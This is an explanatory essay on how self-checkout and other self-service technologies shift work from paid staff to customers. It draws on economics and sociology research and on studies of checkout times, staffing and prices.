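# When automation shifts work onto users rather than eliminating it

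## What does it mean for automation to shift work onto users?

Automation usually means using a machine to do a task that a person used to do, but many machines in shops, banks and filling stations, along with many phone menus and websites, cut the hours a firm buys from its employees by having customers do part of the job. The best-known example is self-checkout, where shoppers use a machine or app to scan and pay for goods themselves. AI customer service and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of several steps, such as buying something, with little step-by-step direction) now raise the same question of how much work disappears and how much only moves to someone else.

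Supermarket checkout is a useful first example because its work consists of small tasks that anyone can watch. At a conventional lane, a cashier scans the packaged goods, recognizes and weighs the loose produce, bags everything (sometimes with help), takes payment and checks the age of people buying alcohol. The cashier also handles every item, which makes theft harder. With self-checkout, the cashier no longer does all of these tasks. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre (2025), in *Pseudo-Automation*, describe the usual self-checkout as a touch screen, a scanning area and a bagging area, with software that stops shoppers from doing certain things without an employee's permission.

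| Task | At a staffed lane | At a typical self-checkout | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan packaged goods | Cashier | Shopper | To the customer |
| Identify and weigh loose produce | Cashier, often from memory | Shopper, through menus on a screen | To the customer |
| Bag | Cashier or bagger | Shopper | To the customer |
| Take payment | Cashier | Shopper pays the machine, which records the sale | Partly eliminated, partly to the customer |
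| Check age | Cashier | Attendant, who walks over | To other staff |
| Prevent theft | Cashier | Scales and cameras, plus a watching attendant | Partly eliminated, partly to other staff |
| Clear false alarms, help stuck shoppers | Nobody | Attendant | Newly created |

Automation can eliminate a task, move it to customers or other staff, or create a new one. Which of these happens depends more on the machine's design than on the nature of the task. In 2016 Panasonic demonstrated a checkout in Osaka with a computerized basket that detected the goods inside and added up the price, according to Fortune (2016). The base of the basket then slid away and the shopping dropped into a bag, so nobody had to scan or bag anything. The clothing chain Uniqlo gets a similar result with radio tags on its garments. Barcodes had already freed cashiers from memorizing prices in the 1970s, and the economist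 Emek Basker found that early scanners raised a store's labor productivity by about 4.5 percent in the first few years.

Even within a single product, the job of bagging moved between staff and shoppers. Hogben (2018), the head of a rival checkout firm, recounts that the "Automatic Checkout Machine" that the Florida company CheckRobot unveiled in 1987 had shoppers scan their goods and send them down a conveyor to a bagger, and that one cashier then took payment for three machines. Three years later, a CheckRobot executive told Schoenburg (1990), an Associated Press reporter, about children who scanned the groceries while their mother bagged them at the other end.

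### Why "automated" covers all of this

People scanned the items, bagged them and took payment at that 1987 machine, but its maker still called it automatic. The word describes the equipment, or perhaps the missing cashier, and doesn't specify who does the work. A July 1972 newspaper caption, reproduced in the magazine Limn, hailed a new scanner at a Kroger supermarket as a possible forerunner of "automatic supermarket checkout". It also names the employee who stood beside the scanner and keyed in whatever it could not read.

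The same ambiguity exists in much more advanced systems. Amazon's Just Walk Out uses cameras and sensors to track what shoppers take from the shelves and charges them as they leave. Moradi and colleagues cite a 2024 report in The Information, a technology news site, that about 1,000 workers in India had manually reviewed about 70 percent of its transactions in 2022. Amazon denied this and said the workers were doing ordinary data labeling for its AI. If the report was right, much of the cashier's job had moved to workers in India, and shoppers had no way of seeing this.

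*Paid labor* is the hours that a firm buys from employees or contractors. *Customer labor* is the unpaid time and effort that a customer puts into producing a service, such as scanning, searching or filling in forms. A *work transfer*, a term from the sociologist Nona Glazer, happens when a firm moves a task from paid staff to customers without eliminating it. Glazer (1993) studied shops and health care, and argued that managers in both cut costs by shifting work from paid women workers to women as family members, who did the clerk's work in the store and the nurse's work at home.

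Moradi and colleagues call this *pseudo-automation*, in which a machine passes a task to an unpaid customer when one might have expected it to do the task itself. They give no test for how much of the task must shift before the term applies, and it is a little harsh for self-checkout, which does total the bill and take the money. But the term rightly emphasizes where the task ends up. "So-so technology", the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's term for automation that displaces workers while raising productivity only a little, is different because it need not give the customer anything to do.

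### Counting the customer's time

*Total work* is paid labor plus customer labor plus customers' waiting time, for the same result. The reasoning behind it comes from the economist Walter Oi. Textbook economics treats a firm's output as a function of its labor and capital. Oi (1992), in *Productivity in the Distributive Trades*, argued that a shop needs a further term, and wrote

f(L, K, N) = X

where L is hired labor, K is capital, N is the input of the customers and X is the output. Leave out N, and the statistics go wrong in a predictable direction. A filling station that switches to self-service replaces hired labor with the driver's, and the official measure of output per employee hour rises even if filling the tank takes exactly as much human effort as before. (Oi thought self-service fuel had brought real gains too.)

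Waiting time should be counted too, as an example in Sherwin Rosen's comment on Oi's paper shows. During the energy crisis of the 1970s, American filling stations opened for only a few hours a day and drivers sat in long lines. Rosen pointed out that measured productivity at those stations would have shown enormous gains, while their service fell dramatically. The measure left out the hours drivers lost in line.

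Suppose, using invented numbers, that a shopper at a staffed lane queues for four minutes and then waits three more while the cashier works. The cashier's three minutes of paid labor and the shopper's seven minutes of waiting make ten minutes of total work. At self-checkout, the same shopper queues for one minute, spends five scanning and bagging, and takes up one minute of an attendant's time. Total work falls to seven minutes, and the store pays for a third as much labor as before. If the queue for the machines is also four minutes long, total work is back at ten, and a barcode that is hard to scan pushes it higher. The store saves the same amount in each case because it doesn't pay for the shopper's extra time.

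The result also matters when comparing work before and after automation. Oi wanted economists to measure retail work up to the point where customers have what they came for, such as gasoline in the tank or a cheesecake on a plate. By that standard, a checkout is incomplete if it was quick because the shopper rang up the wrong kind of lemons.

### A century of self-service

Before the First World War, an American grocery shopper handed a list to a clerk, who fetched the goods. When Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly store in Memphis in September 1916, shoppers walked the aisles with a basket and collected the goods themselves. Self-service groceries already existed, although writers often call Piggly Wiggly the first. Tennessee Magazine traced a "grocerteria" in Walla Walla, Washington, to 1913, and several more in Arizona and California before 1916. Saunders built the first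 large self-service chain, with some 1,200 or 1,300 stores by 1922, depending on the source.

One aim of Saunders's 1917 patent, *Self-serving store*, was "to dispense with the employment of many clerks". Paid staff still checked, wrapped and took payment for the goods at the exit. The plans also included galleries above the shelves, from which a "floor-walker" could instruct shoppers who did not know the method and supervise everyone else. Customers took over fetching the goods, and watching them do it became a new job. The American Planning Association's *Self-Service Gasoline Stations* records that, decades later, operators of self-service stations similarly argued that their attendant was really a "supervisor" who could order a motorist to put out a cigarette. An attendant who oversees six self-checkout machines has a similar role.

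Saunders then tried to eliminate the fetching. His Keedoozle ("key does all"), introduced in 1937, displayed each product in a glass case. Shoppers put a key into a slot below the items they wanted, which punched holes in a paper tape attached to the key. A cashier fed the tape into a machine that added up the bill and sent the goods down a conveyor belt. Prices ran 10 to 15 percent below competitors'. TIME's *Keedoozle, We Hardly Knew Ye* recounts three attempts, all of which failed because the circuits could not handle peak traffic and customers got each other's orders. The last store closed in 1949. Shoppers could do the fetching themselves with only shelves, baskets and a turnstile, but eliminating it required machinery that 1940s engineers could not make reliable. This probably helps explain why other grocers copied Saunders's self-service stores instead.

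Self-service then spread to fuel. Frank Urich opened a self-service station in Los Angeles in 1947, according to *The History of Self-Fueling* by NACS, the American convenience stores' trade association, but state fire codes kept self-service out of most of the country. The number of states allowing it rose from 13 in 1964 to 42 in 1972. Oi puts the share of motorists using self-service pumps at 31 percent in 1976 and 78 percent in 1986. With cash machines, bank customers keyed in their own withdrawals, and with phone menus, callers sorted their own inquiries, which the person answering the phone used to do.

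Self-checkout took a long time to catch on. *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, by the Shift Project, a Harvard research group that surveys service workers, dates the first machines to Kroger stores in Atlanta in 1986. Some trade histories instead place them in a Price Chopper in New York in 1992. The early machines stayed rare. CheckRobot had lanes in 11 supermarkets in 1990, and Zimmerman (1995) reported in Supermarket News that Kroger was still testing four stations in a single Kentucky store and had not decided whether to continue. Moradi and colleagues cite a rise from 6 percent of American supermarkets in 1999 to 38 percent in 2003, and Kroger alone had machines in more than 1,600 stores by 2005. The pandemic brought another surge. By one industry measure, 96 percent of American grocery stores now offer self-checkout, though it handles only 29 percent of grocery transactions.

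Each time more work shifted onto customers, people had stopped noticing the previous shift. When CheckRobot showed its lanes in 1990, a spokesman for the grocery workers' union doubted that customers would find it convenient "to do the work for the store". Those customers had been walking the aisles and carrying goods to the till all their lives. Alexandra Mateescu, who co-wrote Data & Society's *AI in Context* (2019), a field study of grocery and farm technology, told Gizmodo that decades of self-service had made such labor seem natural. Comparisons of self-checkout with staffed lanes therefore count scanning as customer labor but leave out fetching, which both kinds of shopper do and which a shopper in 1910 would have noticed.

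### What to ask of any case

Whether paid hours fell depends on the hours worked by attendants and by anyone who repairs the machines, watches for theft or reviews transactions remotely, as well as on how many cashiers left the lanes. If the manager sends a cashier to stock shelves, hours at the checkout fall but hours in the store may not.

Finding out whether total work fell requires measuring customers' time as well as employees' paid hours. Total work can rise or fall whatever happens to paid hours, as the example of the invented shopper above shows.

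Savings in paid labor can go to the owners, to shoppers as lower prices, or to the remaining staff. A shopper in a hurry may also gain from a short queue, while another struggles with the screen. John Roscoe, who brought remote-controlled self-service pumps to a Colorado store in 1964, said that the business had come over from full-service stations "without their labor expenses", in NACS's *Happy Birthday, Self-Serve Gas* (2018). Saunders claimed in the patent that a self-service grocery could cut the usual profit margin on its goods by more than half and earn as much as before. In effect, he was offering shoppers lower prices in return for collecting their own goods. It is less clear whether today's grocers make the same offer. In an article from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026), the researcher Lajante argues that customers may never receive the value they create by taking over service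 work, and that stores gain twice, because the technology that saves labor also collects data on what people buy.

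## Why do firms automate when total work may not fall?

A store manager thinking of buying self-checkout machines has a fairly simple sum to do. The machines are worth buying if the paid labor they save is worth more than the cost of the machines plus any new losses, mostly from *shrink*, the stock that a retailer loses to theft, error or damage. For each basket of shopping, that means

w × L > k + s

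where w is the cost of an hour of staff time, L is the paid time saved, k is the basket's share of the cost of the machine and s is the new losses.

Automation benefits society as a whole only if total work falls or the service improves enough to make up for the extra work. A store doesn't count shoppers' time when it calculates its savings, so a machine can save the store money while adding to total work, even if the manager has made no mistake.

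### A worked example

In a hypothetical store, a shopper at a staffed lane queues for three minutes, then waits one minute while the cashier rings up the basket. At self-checkout, the shopper takes two minutes to ring up the same basket, and an attendant spends an average of 15 seconds helping.

| Minutes per basket | Staffed lane | Self-checkout, same queue | Self-checkout, queue one minute shorter |
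|---|---|---|---|
| Paid labor | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shopper at the checkout | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Shopper in the queue | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total work | 5 | 5.25 | 4.25 |

Paid time falls by 75 percent whether or not the queue gets shorter, but total work falls only if the wait shortens by more than 15 seconds.

Self-checkout may well save shoppers fifteen seconds of waiting, since several machines fit in the space of a few staffed lanes and can stay open on a quiet morning. But the store also decides how many cashiers to keep. If it closes staffed lanes until the wait is back to three minutes, it saves even more in wages, and shoppers lose the time they had gained.

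The cost of the machines makes the comparison less favorable. Suppose that staff cost $20 an hour, that the machine and new losses cost 15 cents a basket, and that shoppers value their time at $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute. The store saves 25 cents a basket in wages, for a net gain of 10 cents. If the queue doesn't change, the shopper loses a minute, worth 20 cents. The wait would now have to fall by more than half a minute for the store and shopper to gain overall.

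### The full price of shopping

Long before self-checkout was common, Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, gave economists a way to put a price on the shopper's minutes. Economists generally took the cost of a theater ticket or a piece of meat to be its market price. Becker pointed out that seeing a play or eating a meal also takes time, which people could often have spent earning money, so

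full price = money price + (time used × value of that time)

In this view, a household is a "small factory" that combines bought goods with its own time. Milk at home costs either the price of delivered milk or the store price plus the value of the time spent carrying it home. Becker also noted that barbers in wealthier parts of town charged more and served people faster. Their customers paid extra for barbers to sit idle at times so that customers waited less. Similarly, a supermarket that keeps plenty of cashiers on hand is selling shorter waits.

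Becker wrote of queues that time "is a cost to demanders, but is not revenue to suppliers". If a store adds 20 cents to the bill, the shopper loses 20 cents and the store gains it. If the store has the shopper spend another minute scanning, the shopper loses time worth the same amount, but the store gains only what it saves on wages and machines, which was 10 cents in the example.

If shoppers compared full prices and could easily go elsewhere, a store could not do this for long. It would have to cut its prices by at least 20 cents to keep its shoppers, and would lose money on the machines. Economist Daniel Hamermesh relies on this kind of market test in *Self-checkout and Neo-Luddism* (IZA World of Labor, 2019), which opposes an Oregon ballot proposal to limit each store to two machines. He accepts that shoppers scan more slowly than cashiers, but expects shorter waits to more than make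 up for it. If they don't, he argues, customers will stop using the machines and they will disappear.

This test is weaker than it looks. Shoppers choose between the machines and whatever staffed lanes the store has left open, so a long line at the only cashier can make a slow machine the better choice. They can punish the store only by shopping elsewhere, and the nearest rival may have made the same change. An extra minute is also easy to overlook when choosing where to buy a week's food. In *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*, an interview with Brown, Acemoglu gave U.S. airlines as an example of firms that face little competition and keep investing in automated phone service that customers dislike.

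### Rising wages and the self-service economy

The shift toward customer labor also has a slower cause, which applies even where competition is strong. The sociologist Jonathan Gershuny argued in *After Industrial Society?* (1978) that rich countries were becoming a "self-service economy", in which households spend increasingly on equipment that lets them produce services for themselves. Gershuny's *El futuro del empleo en el sector servicios*, the Spanish version of a 1987 essay, starts the argument from factory wages. If output per factory worker and factory wages both grow by 3 percent a year, laundry workers and bus drivers expect their pay to keep up, even though they can't raise their output as fast. Their services therefore become more expensive relative to goods, which economists call the "cost disease". Families respond by buying washing machines and cars, and doing the washing and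 driving themselves.

Gershuny thought this worked for fairly simple services, but that people had no such alternative for education or medicine, at least until recently. Buera and Kaboski (2006), in *The Rise of the Service Economy*, found a similar pattern, in which individual services start in the market and later move into the home with the help of manufactured goods. The service sector still grew because spending on services that need skilled workers rose so much.

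A family that buys a washing machine both pays for it and does the laundry, so it has good reason to count its own time. With self-checkout, the store buys the machine but the shopper does the scanning, so the store has less reason to count that time. Rising wages encourage both purchases, but the family's is much more likely to reduce total work.

Gershuny (2005), in *What do we do in Post-industrial Society?*, found from British time diaries that unpaid shopping and related travel rose from 25 minutes per adult per day in 1961 to 52 minutes in 2001. Paid work for shops and out-of-home leisure, which the published figures combine, fell from 27 minutes to 18, and Gershuny says the retail part nearly halved. He argues that supermarkets cut their costs "by externalising them", as customers drove to larger and more distant stores, fetched the goods and queued to pay. Although paid work fell,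 paid and unpaid time together rose from 52 minutes to 70. This doesn't show that self-service made shopping less efficient, because people in 2001 were richer and bought more, and some of them presumably enjoyed it.

### Why Acemoglu and Restrepo call it so-so

Acemoglu and Restrepo look at automation from the worker's side. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work, which is the *displacement effect*. Automation also lowers costs, which can lead customers to buy more and firms to hire people for the tasks that remain, and this is the *productivity effect*. In its simplest form,

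change in demand for labor = productivity effect − displacement effect

The two effects can differ greatly in size. In the invented example, the cost of checking out a basket falls from about 33 cents to 23 cents. On a $50 basket, that 10-cent saving is 0.2 percent of the bill. Even if the store passes on the whole saving and shoppers buy 0.2 percent more, that creates almost no new work, while paid time at the checkout falls by three-quarters.

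A firm has reason to automate as soon as a machine is slightly cheaper than a worker, so it can displace many people for a small saving. In the interview with Brown, Acemoglu gives the example of a company that spends $1 million on technology instead of paying workers the same amount. The company is no worse off, but the workers are, and the company has no reason to consider their loss. Workers also come with costs that machines don't, such as fringe benefits, which give the firm slightly more reason to automate.

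Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technology" for cases like these, including self-checkout and automated phone service. In *Study*, an MIT News article, Dizikes (2022) quoted Acemoglu calling self-checkout "a labor-shifting device, rather than a productivity-increasing device". Some firms buy such technology without expecting even a small saving. Brown lists hype among Acemoglu's explanations, with Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant as the example. It caused delays and breakdowns, and Elon Musk later called it a mistake. Other firms accept poor results for years because they hope to collect data and improve the technology before their rivals do. Acemoglu also thought that self-checkout could become efficient within 10 or 15 years, once machines could read the contents of a cart without much scanning. Uniqlo's radio tags already do something close to this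 for clothes.

Restrepo's later survey of the research, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds wide qualitative support for the displacement effect. According to Dizikes, the two economists compared about 500 demographic groups in the United States and attributed to automation 50 to 70 percent of the change in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016. That figure covers factory robots and software of all kinds, so it doesn't isolate the effect of self-checkout.

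Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self-checkout* quotes a report by MIT's Task Force on the Work of the Future, which reasoned that the machines probably raise productivity somewhat, since firms would otherwise "presumably stick with human workers". The task force objected that they displace more workers for each bit of productivity gained than an invention such as electric lighting does. But a firm's decision to automate is reliable evidence of higher productivity only if the firm pays for all the labor involved. The store in the example would buy the machines even if the queue stayed the same, although each basket then takes more work in total.

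Customers can still benefit from worse service if prices fall enough. A footnote in the task force's report gives the example of Walmart, which offered cheaper goods and little customer service at extremely low prices. The footnote counts this as a rise in productivity if the price falls by proportionally more than the quality. Whether self-checkout meets that test depends on how much of the saving reaches shoppers.

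### Do customers get the savings?

A cashier interviewed for the Brookings article described a man at self-checkout who asked for an employee discount because "I rang my own stuff up, so I work here".

Hamermesh argues that because retail is highly competitive, lower costs lead to lower prices, and customers then buy more, which offsets some of the lost jobs. The economist Paul Ormerod thinks automated answering systems and self-checkout have done little to reduce bank charges or supermarket bills. Neither offers price data for self-checkout.

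There is better evidence for gasoline, because Oregon lifted its ban on self-service only in counties with fewer than 40,000 people, starting in 2018. The economist Vitor Melo compared the change in prices there with the change where the rules stayed the same. Melo reports that prices fell by 4.4 cents a gallon, or about $90 a year for a household with three drivers, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey* (2022). A New Jersey trade association's former director had predicted a saving of 15 cents or more if that state lifted its own ban, according to Melo's Cato Institute brief, *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices*.

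On a ten-gallon fill, 4.4 cents a gallon comes to 44 cents, which is worth a little over two minutes of the driver's time at the $12 an hour assumed earlier. Pumping gas probably adds less time than that, because the driver would otherwise sit in the car while an attendant did it, so most drivers likely benefit. Someone who has trouble getting out of the car may not.

Groceries may not work the same way. Filling stations sell nearly identical products and post their prices on large signs, so drivers can easily compare them. A supermarket could spread a saving of 10 cents a basket across thousands of prices, where shoppers and economists would have trouble finding it. Melo's result shows that some of the savings from self-service can reach customers, but calculating the share would also require knowing how much the stations saved.

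Hamermesh also compares limits on self-checkout to banning barcodes, which would bring back the jobs of the people who once stamped a price on every item. But barcodes made groceries cheaper by eliminating the stamping without shifting it to shoppers, so the comparison is of little use for judging technology that gives shoppers more to do.

### Control, privacy and idle time

Customers might get more than lower prices in return for doing the work themselves. Some like to pack their own bags or check each price as it comes up, and some would rather not hand a pregnancy test to a cashier. For them, two minutes at the machine may be better than one at the till, so counting only minutes misses the benefit. This is a reasonable argument for offering self-checkout, but a weaker one for closing the staffed lanes, since shoppers who prefer a cashier then lose out.

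Another argument is that self-checkout uses time that would otherwise be wasted. At a staffed lane, a basket takes a minute of both the cashier's and the shopper's time, though only the cashier is working. Scanning the same basket takes the shopper two minutes, but one of them replaces the minute spent waiting at the staffed lane, so the shopper spends only one extra minute. This is why the worked example nearly breaks even.

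How much this matters depends on what the shopper would have done while waiting. Someone who reads messages in the queue loses less than the full waiting time, and can't read them while scanning. Timing also matters. Becker noted that people often give up less by spending an hour in the evening or on a weekend, when many firms are closed, and that a famous ocean liner included a weekend in each Atlantic crossing for that reason. A customer who pays a bill online at ten at night may spend as many minutes as one who goes to the bank at noon, but probably gives up less.

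### What productivity figures leave out

Official statistics can't settle any of this because, as Oi argued, output per paid hour leaves out customers' time. In the worked example with an unchanged queue, the checkout's output rises from 60 to 240 baskets per paid hour but falls from 12 to about 11.4 baskets per hour of total work. The official figures cover whole stores and industries, so the rise would be much smaller there, but they would still show a rise when output per hour of total work had fallen.

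The reason is the *production boundary*, the line between activities that count toward gross domestic product (GDP) and those that don't. *Do-it-yourself Digital* (Coyle, 2019) explains that the international rules include most of what people sell and goods that households make for themselves, such as homegrown food, but exclude most services that households provide for themselves. Doing laundry at a launderette adds to GDP, but doing it at home does not. The stated grounds for excluding these services include their small effect on the rest of the economy and their lack of market prices.

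One large exception is the rent that homeowners would pay to live in their own homes, which statisticians estimate and count in GDP. Coyle points out that this is no different in principle from the washing machine. Britain's statistics office valued unpaid household services and volunteering, which GDP leaves out, at about £1,019 billion in 2014, when GDP was about £1,817 billion.

Moving work to customers doesn't always raise measured productivity as it did at Oi's filling station. When people book their own holidays instead of using a travel agent, part of the agent's service leaves the market, along with its sales and paid hours. Coyle argues that this can make measured growth look too slow, since the work that moved may be the part that improved fastest. Becker had noticed the same thing in barbershops. Safety and electric razors saved men the trip, the wait and some of the shaving time,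 but barbers' own productivity barely rose because the shaves had moved to the home.

Coyle uses British banking to show how large the change might be. The number of bank branches fell by 34 percent after 2003, and the share of adults who banked online rose from 30 percent in 2007 to 63 percent in 2017. Measured productivity in finance fell by about 18 percent from 2008, though the financial crisis could easily explain much of that. Coyle thinks that online services almost certainly take customers less time than going to a branch and queuing, but says that the available statistics can't show how much time people spend on them. Britain ran full time-use surveys in 2000–01 and 2014–15, with nothing comparable in between, so they missed most of the years in which online banking spread.

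## Does self-checkout save work once shoppers and staff are both counted?

Researchers have measured some parts of the total work at a checkout, such as transaction times and the number of cashiers, but in different stores, countries and decades.

### Do shoppers take longer?

Kroger, one of the first chains to install self-checkout machines, did not expect them to save shoppers time. In 1987 Donald Dufek, a group vice president at Kroger, told The Oklahoman that "it takes the consumer longer to do her own checkout", but that she "perceives it is faster, because she's doing it herself". WebJosh's *'It Sucks, And I Hate It'*, which repeats the remark, also says the early machines cut cashier costs by 60 percent, but gives no source. Dufek gave no timings, but he had little reason to criticize equipment his own company was trying out.

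Rebecca Taylor, an economist at the University of Illinois, and three colleagues used scanner records from a large grocery chain in and around Washington, D.C., from 2008 to 2011, when the chain was first installing self-checkout. Transactions with a cashier were 100 seconds shorter on average than self-checkout ones, according to the university's *Consumers prefer self-checkout when buying stigmatized products, study shows*. Taylor suggested that self-checkout may seem quicker because shoppers are doing all the work themselves.

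Whether 100 seconds is too much depends on how long the cashier would have taken. At a staffed lane, the cashier works for c seconds and the shopper stands there for the same c seconds, which makes 2c of total work apart from the queue. At self-checkout, the shopper takes k times as long as the cashier would, and uses an average of a seconds of an attendant's time. If the queues are equally long, self-checkout reduces total work only when

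kc + a < 2c

or, put differently, when k < 2 − a/c. Shoppers can be slower than cashiers, but they must take less than twice as long, and the attendant's time uses up part of that margin. A gap of 100 seconds means that the shopper takes c + 100 seconds, so self-checkout comes out ahead if the cashier would have spent more than 100 + a seconds on the basket. With 15 seconds of help, as in the earlier invented store, a basket has to take a cashier nearly two minutes before the machine saves any work. A week's shopping for a family may well pass that test, and a sandwich and a drink won't.

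The 100 seconds is an average, and the gap presumably grows with the number of items. It may also be out of date, since shoppers in 2008 were still learning to use the machines. On the other hand, people tended to take fresh produce, flowers and bulky bags of dog food to a cashier. If the average doesn't adjust for this, self-checkout took longer even with easier baskets, and the gap for identical baskets was wider.

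### Do the machines shorten the queue?

The Illinois figure covers the transaction but not the wait before it, and the evidence on waiting is much weaker. The retail analyst Greg Buzek told Marketplace (2006) that people bought less gum and fewer magazines at self-checkout, partly because they weren't waiting in line as long. But he also said they had to concentrate on scanning, which would reduce gum sales too. Buzek, who co-wrote a consultancy's report on the self-checkout market that year, was giving a trade analyst's explanation, not a measurement of waiting time.

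Whether the queue shrinks depends on how many machines the store installs. If a cashier takes two minutes per basket, two staffed lanes clear 60 baskets an hour. A shopper who takes 100 seconds longer uses a machine for 3 minutes and 40 seconds, so each machine clears about 16 baskets an hour. Six machines clear 98, and the queue shrinks. Four clear only 65, barely more than the two lanes, and if one breaks down, the other three clear 49 and the queue grows.

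When checkouts are near capacity, small delays matter a lot. *A Mixed Bag* (Taylor, 2020) found that local rules banning or taxing disposable bags lengthened the average supermarket checkout by 3 percent. Because each slow customer holds up everyone behind, the delays compounded into greater congestion. A self-checkout customer who can't find the code for fennel also holds up the people behind, although when several machines share a line, the others can keep moving.

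Stores also influence how long the lines at staffed lanes are. The union that represents Canadian grocery workers says that some companies deliberately understaff their tills, limit cashiers to cash-only transactions and tell employees to redirect shoppers to the machines (Ulrich, 2026, *The cost of convenience*). The union has an interest in the matter, but such understaffing would make self-checkout look faster in any comparison.

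### Privacy, effort and loyalty

Taylor and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy, particularly for purchases that people find embarrassing, such as condoms, pregnancy tests and hemorrhoid cream. They examined every afternoon transaction at 51 stores over three years. Self-checkout handled 19 percent of all items, but 42 percent of condoms and 43 percent of pregnancy tests. The preference for self-checkout on these items remained after they accounted for basket size and for fresh produce, which shoppers have to look up and weigh.

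The researchers estimate that shoppers will accept extra time worth 8.5 cents to buy such items privately, according to the abstract quoted in The Dangerous Economist's *Does automation reduce stigma?* (2025). At the $12 an hour assumed earlier, that is about 25 seconds. This benefit is small next to an average gap of 100 seconds, and it applies to only a few purchases.

They also compared a random sample of transactions from 30 stores before and after the machines arrived, looking for purchases that people had previously been too embarrassed to make. The university reports higher sales of condoms, bowel treatments and yeast infection products, but no rise for period products, which people presumably have to buy either way. The abstract more cautiously describes the effects as "positive but noisy". Taylor concluded that switching a store entirely to self-checkout would not make its customers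 better off, because they benefit from having a choice.

The effort shoppers put in counts against self-checkout. Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* describes five studies by Yanliu Huang and Farhana Nusrat, who recruited participants online and asked how loyal they felt to a store. In the first study, people who had gone to a cashier on their latest grocery trip reported more loyalty. This alone proves little, since people who like a store may also like chatting with its cashiers. In the next three studies, participants imagined a shopping trip in which either a cashier scanned and bagged their goods or they did it themselves. Those who imagined doing it themselves felt less loyal, mainly when the basket held more than 15 items. The effort a cashier saved shoppers and their feeling that they were entitled to service from the store accounted for the difference.

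In the fifth study, participants read either a neutral passage about trees or one about how completing an effortful task can feel rewarding, then went on a real shopping trip within five days and uploaded the receipt. Among those who had read about effort, self-checkout users felt about as loyal as those who had used a cashier. Huang and Nusrat suggest that retailers could encourage shoppers to see the extra effort as rewarding. But the passage changed how people felt about scanning their groceries without removing any of the scanning, so a shopper's satisfaction isn't evidence that the work has gone. The loyalty measure also relied on what people said they would do, and none of the five studies tracked whether they came back.

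### What if the customer only pays?

A store can also transfer only payment to the customer. Supermarkets in Japan, China and Singapore use checkouts where the cashier scans and packs the goods and the customer pays at a separate machine. *Automation Enables Specialization* (Gong and Png, 2022) reports a field experiment in four Singapore stores that temporarily had both these checkouts and ordinary lanes. Over 38 days, managers rotated the same cashiers between the two. Cashiers scanned items over 10 percent faster when they didn't have to take payment, and the slowest cashiers improved the most.

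Gong and Png attribute this to the strain of doing two jobs at once. At ordinary lanes, a cashier who scanned 1 percent faster took about 0.66 percent longer to collect payment, as if both tasks drew on the same limited attention. Customers have to hand over money or a card at any checkout, so handling payment themselves adds less to their work than scanning and bagging would. The cashier keeps scanning, the task where training helps most. The experiment measured cashiers' speed, so a full count would also need to include any time customers lost walking to the payment machine and using it. Gong and Png also couldn't entirely rule out that customers behaved differently at the two kinds of counter.

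### Did stores employ fewer cashiers?

Self-checkout in its usual form should cut paid time at the tills, and the clearest test comes from an office-supply chain in South Korea. In *From Human Cashiers to Machine*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues used daily records from 20 stores between January 2021 and May 2023, a period in which three of the stores adopted self-checkout. They compared the change in those three stores with the change in the other 17, which removes trends that affected every store. As a check, they repeated the comparison using only the non-adopters most similar to the adopters.

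| Change after self-checkout | All 17 other stores | One similar store per adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at staffed tills | −15.9% | −14.8% |
| Average value of those sales | +7.4% | +4.7% |
| Number of cashiers working | −4.1% | No clear change |
| Sales per cashier | −9.9% | −16.1% |

The average store had 2.6 cashiers ringing up sales on a given day, so a 4.1 percent fall is about a tenth of one cashier. Sales at the staffed tills fell by about 16 percent, roughly four times as much. Kim and colleagues say in some passages that staffing is "stable" and the machines support workers, and in others that stores need fewer cashiers. Either reading fits a change this small, which also disappears in the stricter comparison.

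Sales per cashier leave out everything that customers rang up themselves, so the drop doesn't mean that the stores became less productive. Kim and colleagues suggest that customers may have begun making fewer, larger purchases, but a simpler explanation is that people buying one small item, such as a pen, used the machine. They also counted cashiers rather than hours, so a cashier who worked two hours counts the same as one who worked eight. With only three adopters, one manager's decision not to replace someone who left could account for much of the result, however many days of data the study has.

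In *The End of the (Checkout) Line?*, the sociologist Christopher Andrews traces American grocery employment from 1990 to 2012, as self-checkout spread widely. Employment fell from 2000 to 2004 and from 2008 to 2010, but both falls coincided with recessions, and jobs came back afterwards. He argues that if stores were using the machines to cut staff, employment should have kept falling.

That argument is only partly convincing, because the totals include bakers, butchers and people who stock shelves. Grocery employment can rise while cashiers' jobs disappear, and something like this seems to have happened later. Carré, Tilly and colleagues (2020), in *Change and Uncertainty, Not Apocalypse*, report that grocery jobs grew briskly after 2011 and then leveled off, while grocery cashiers, most of them women, took "significant hits". Some of the new work was filling online orders. When customers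 order online and collect their shopping, paid staff pick the items from the shelves, as clerks did before Piggly Wiggly.

Even a precise count of cashiers would not isolate the effect of self-checkout. Carré and colleagues attribute retail job losses partly to online shopping and partly to the growth of discounters, which run their stores with fewer people. Official projections of cashier jobs are also weak evidence of self-checkout's effect. Cashier jobs can decline as predicted because people order their groceries online, and a recession or a pandemic can make a projection wrong.

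### Where the savings went

Andrews also interviewed 15 store managers and a union president about a unionized supermarket chain in the northeastern United States, which he calls SuperFood. These interviews explain more than the national figures do. The managers weren't laying anyone off. Starting pay was $6.60 an hour, while nearby fast-food restaurants offered $9 or $10, and one manager said he would hire 20 cashiers the next day if he could. A customer service manager who ran the checkouts when the machines arrived said she had scheduled at least as many hours as before.

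SuperFood's union contract also barred it from laying people off because of the machines. Another manager, whom Andrews calls Barry, said head office told stores not to cut hours and to find the savings through attrition instead. If a cashier who worked twenty hours a week left, the store might not replace them, and everyone else kept their hours. A manager who is still short of staff can therefore see no change, even though the store is paying for fewer hours than it otherwise would have.

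One of the 22 people Moradi and colleagues interviewed ran a small convenience store on a military base that had lost one of its three employees to retirement. He asked for a replacement, but after the pandemic cut sales he got a self-checkout machine instead, which the general manager jokingly called his third employee. A manager at a health-food store said that nobody there had lost hours. The company had cut the checkout budget, but the store had never been able to hire enough people to use all of it.

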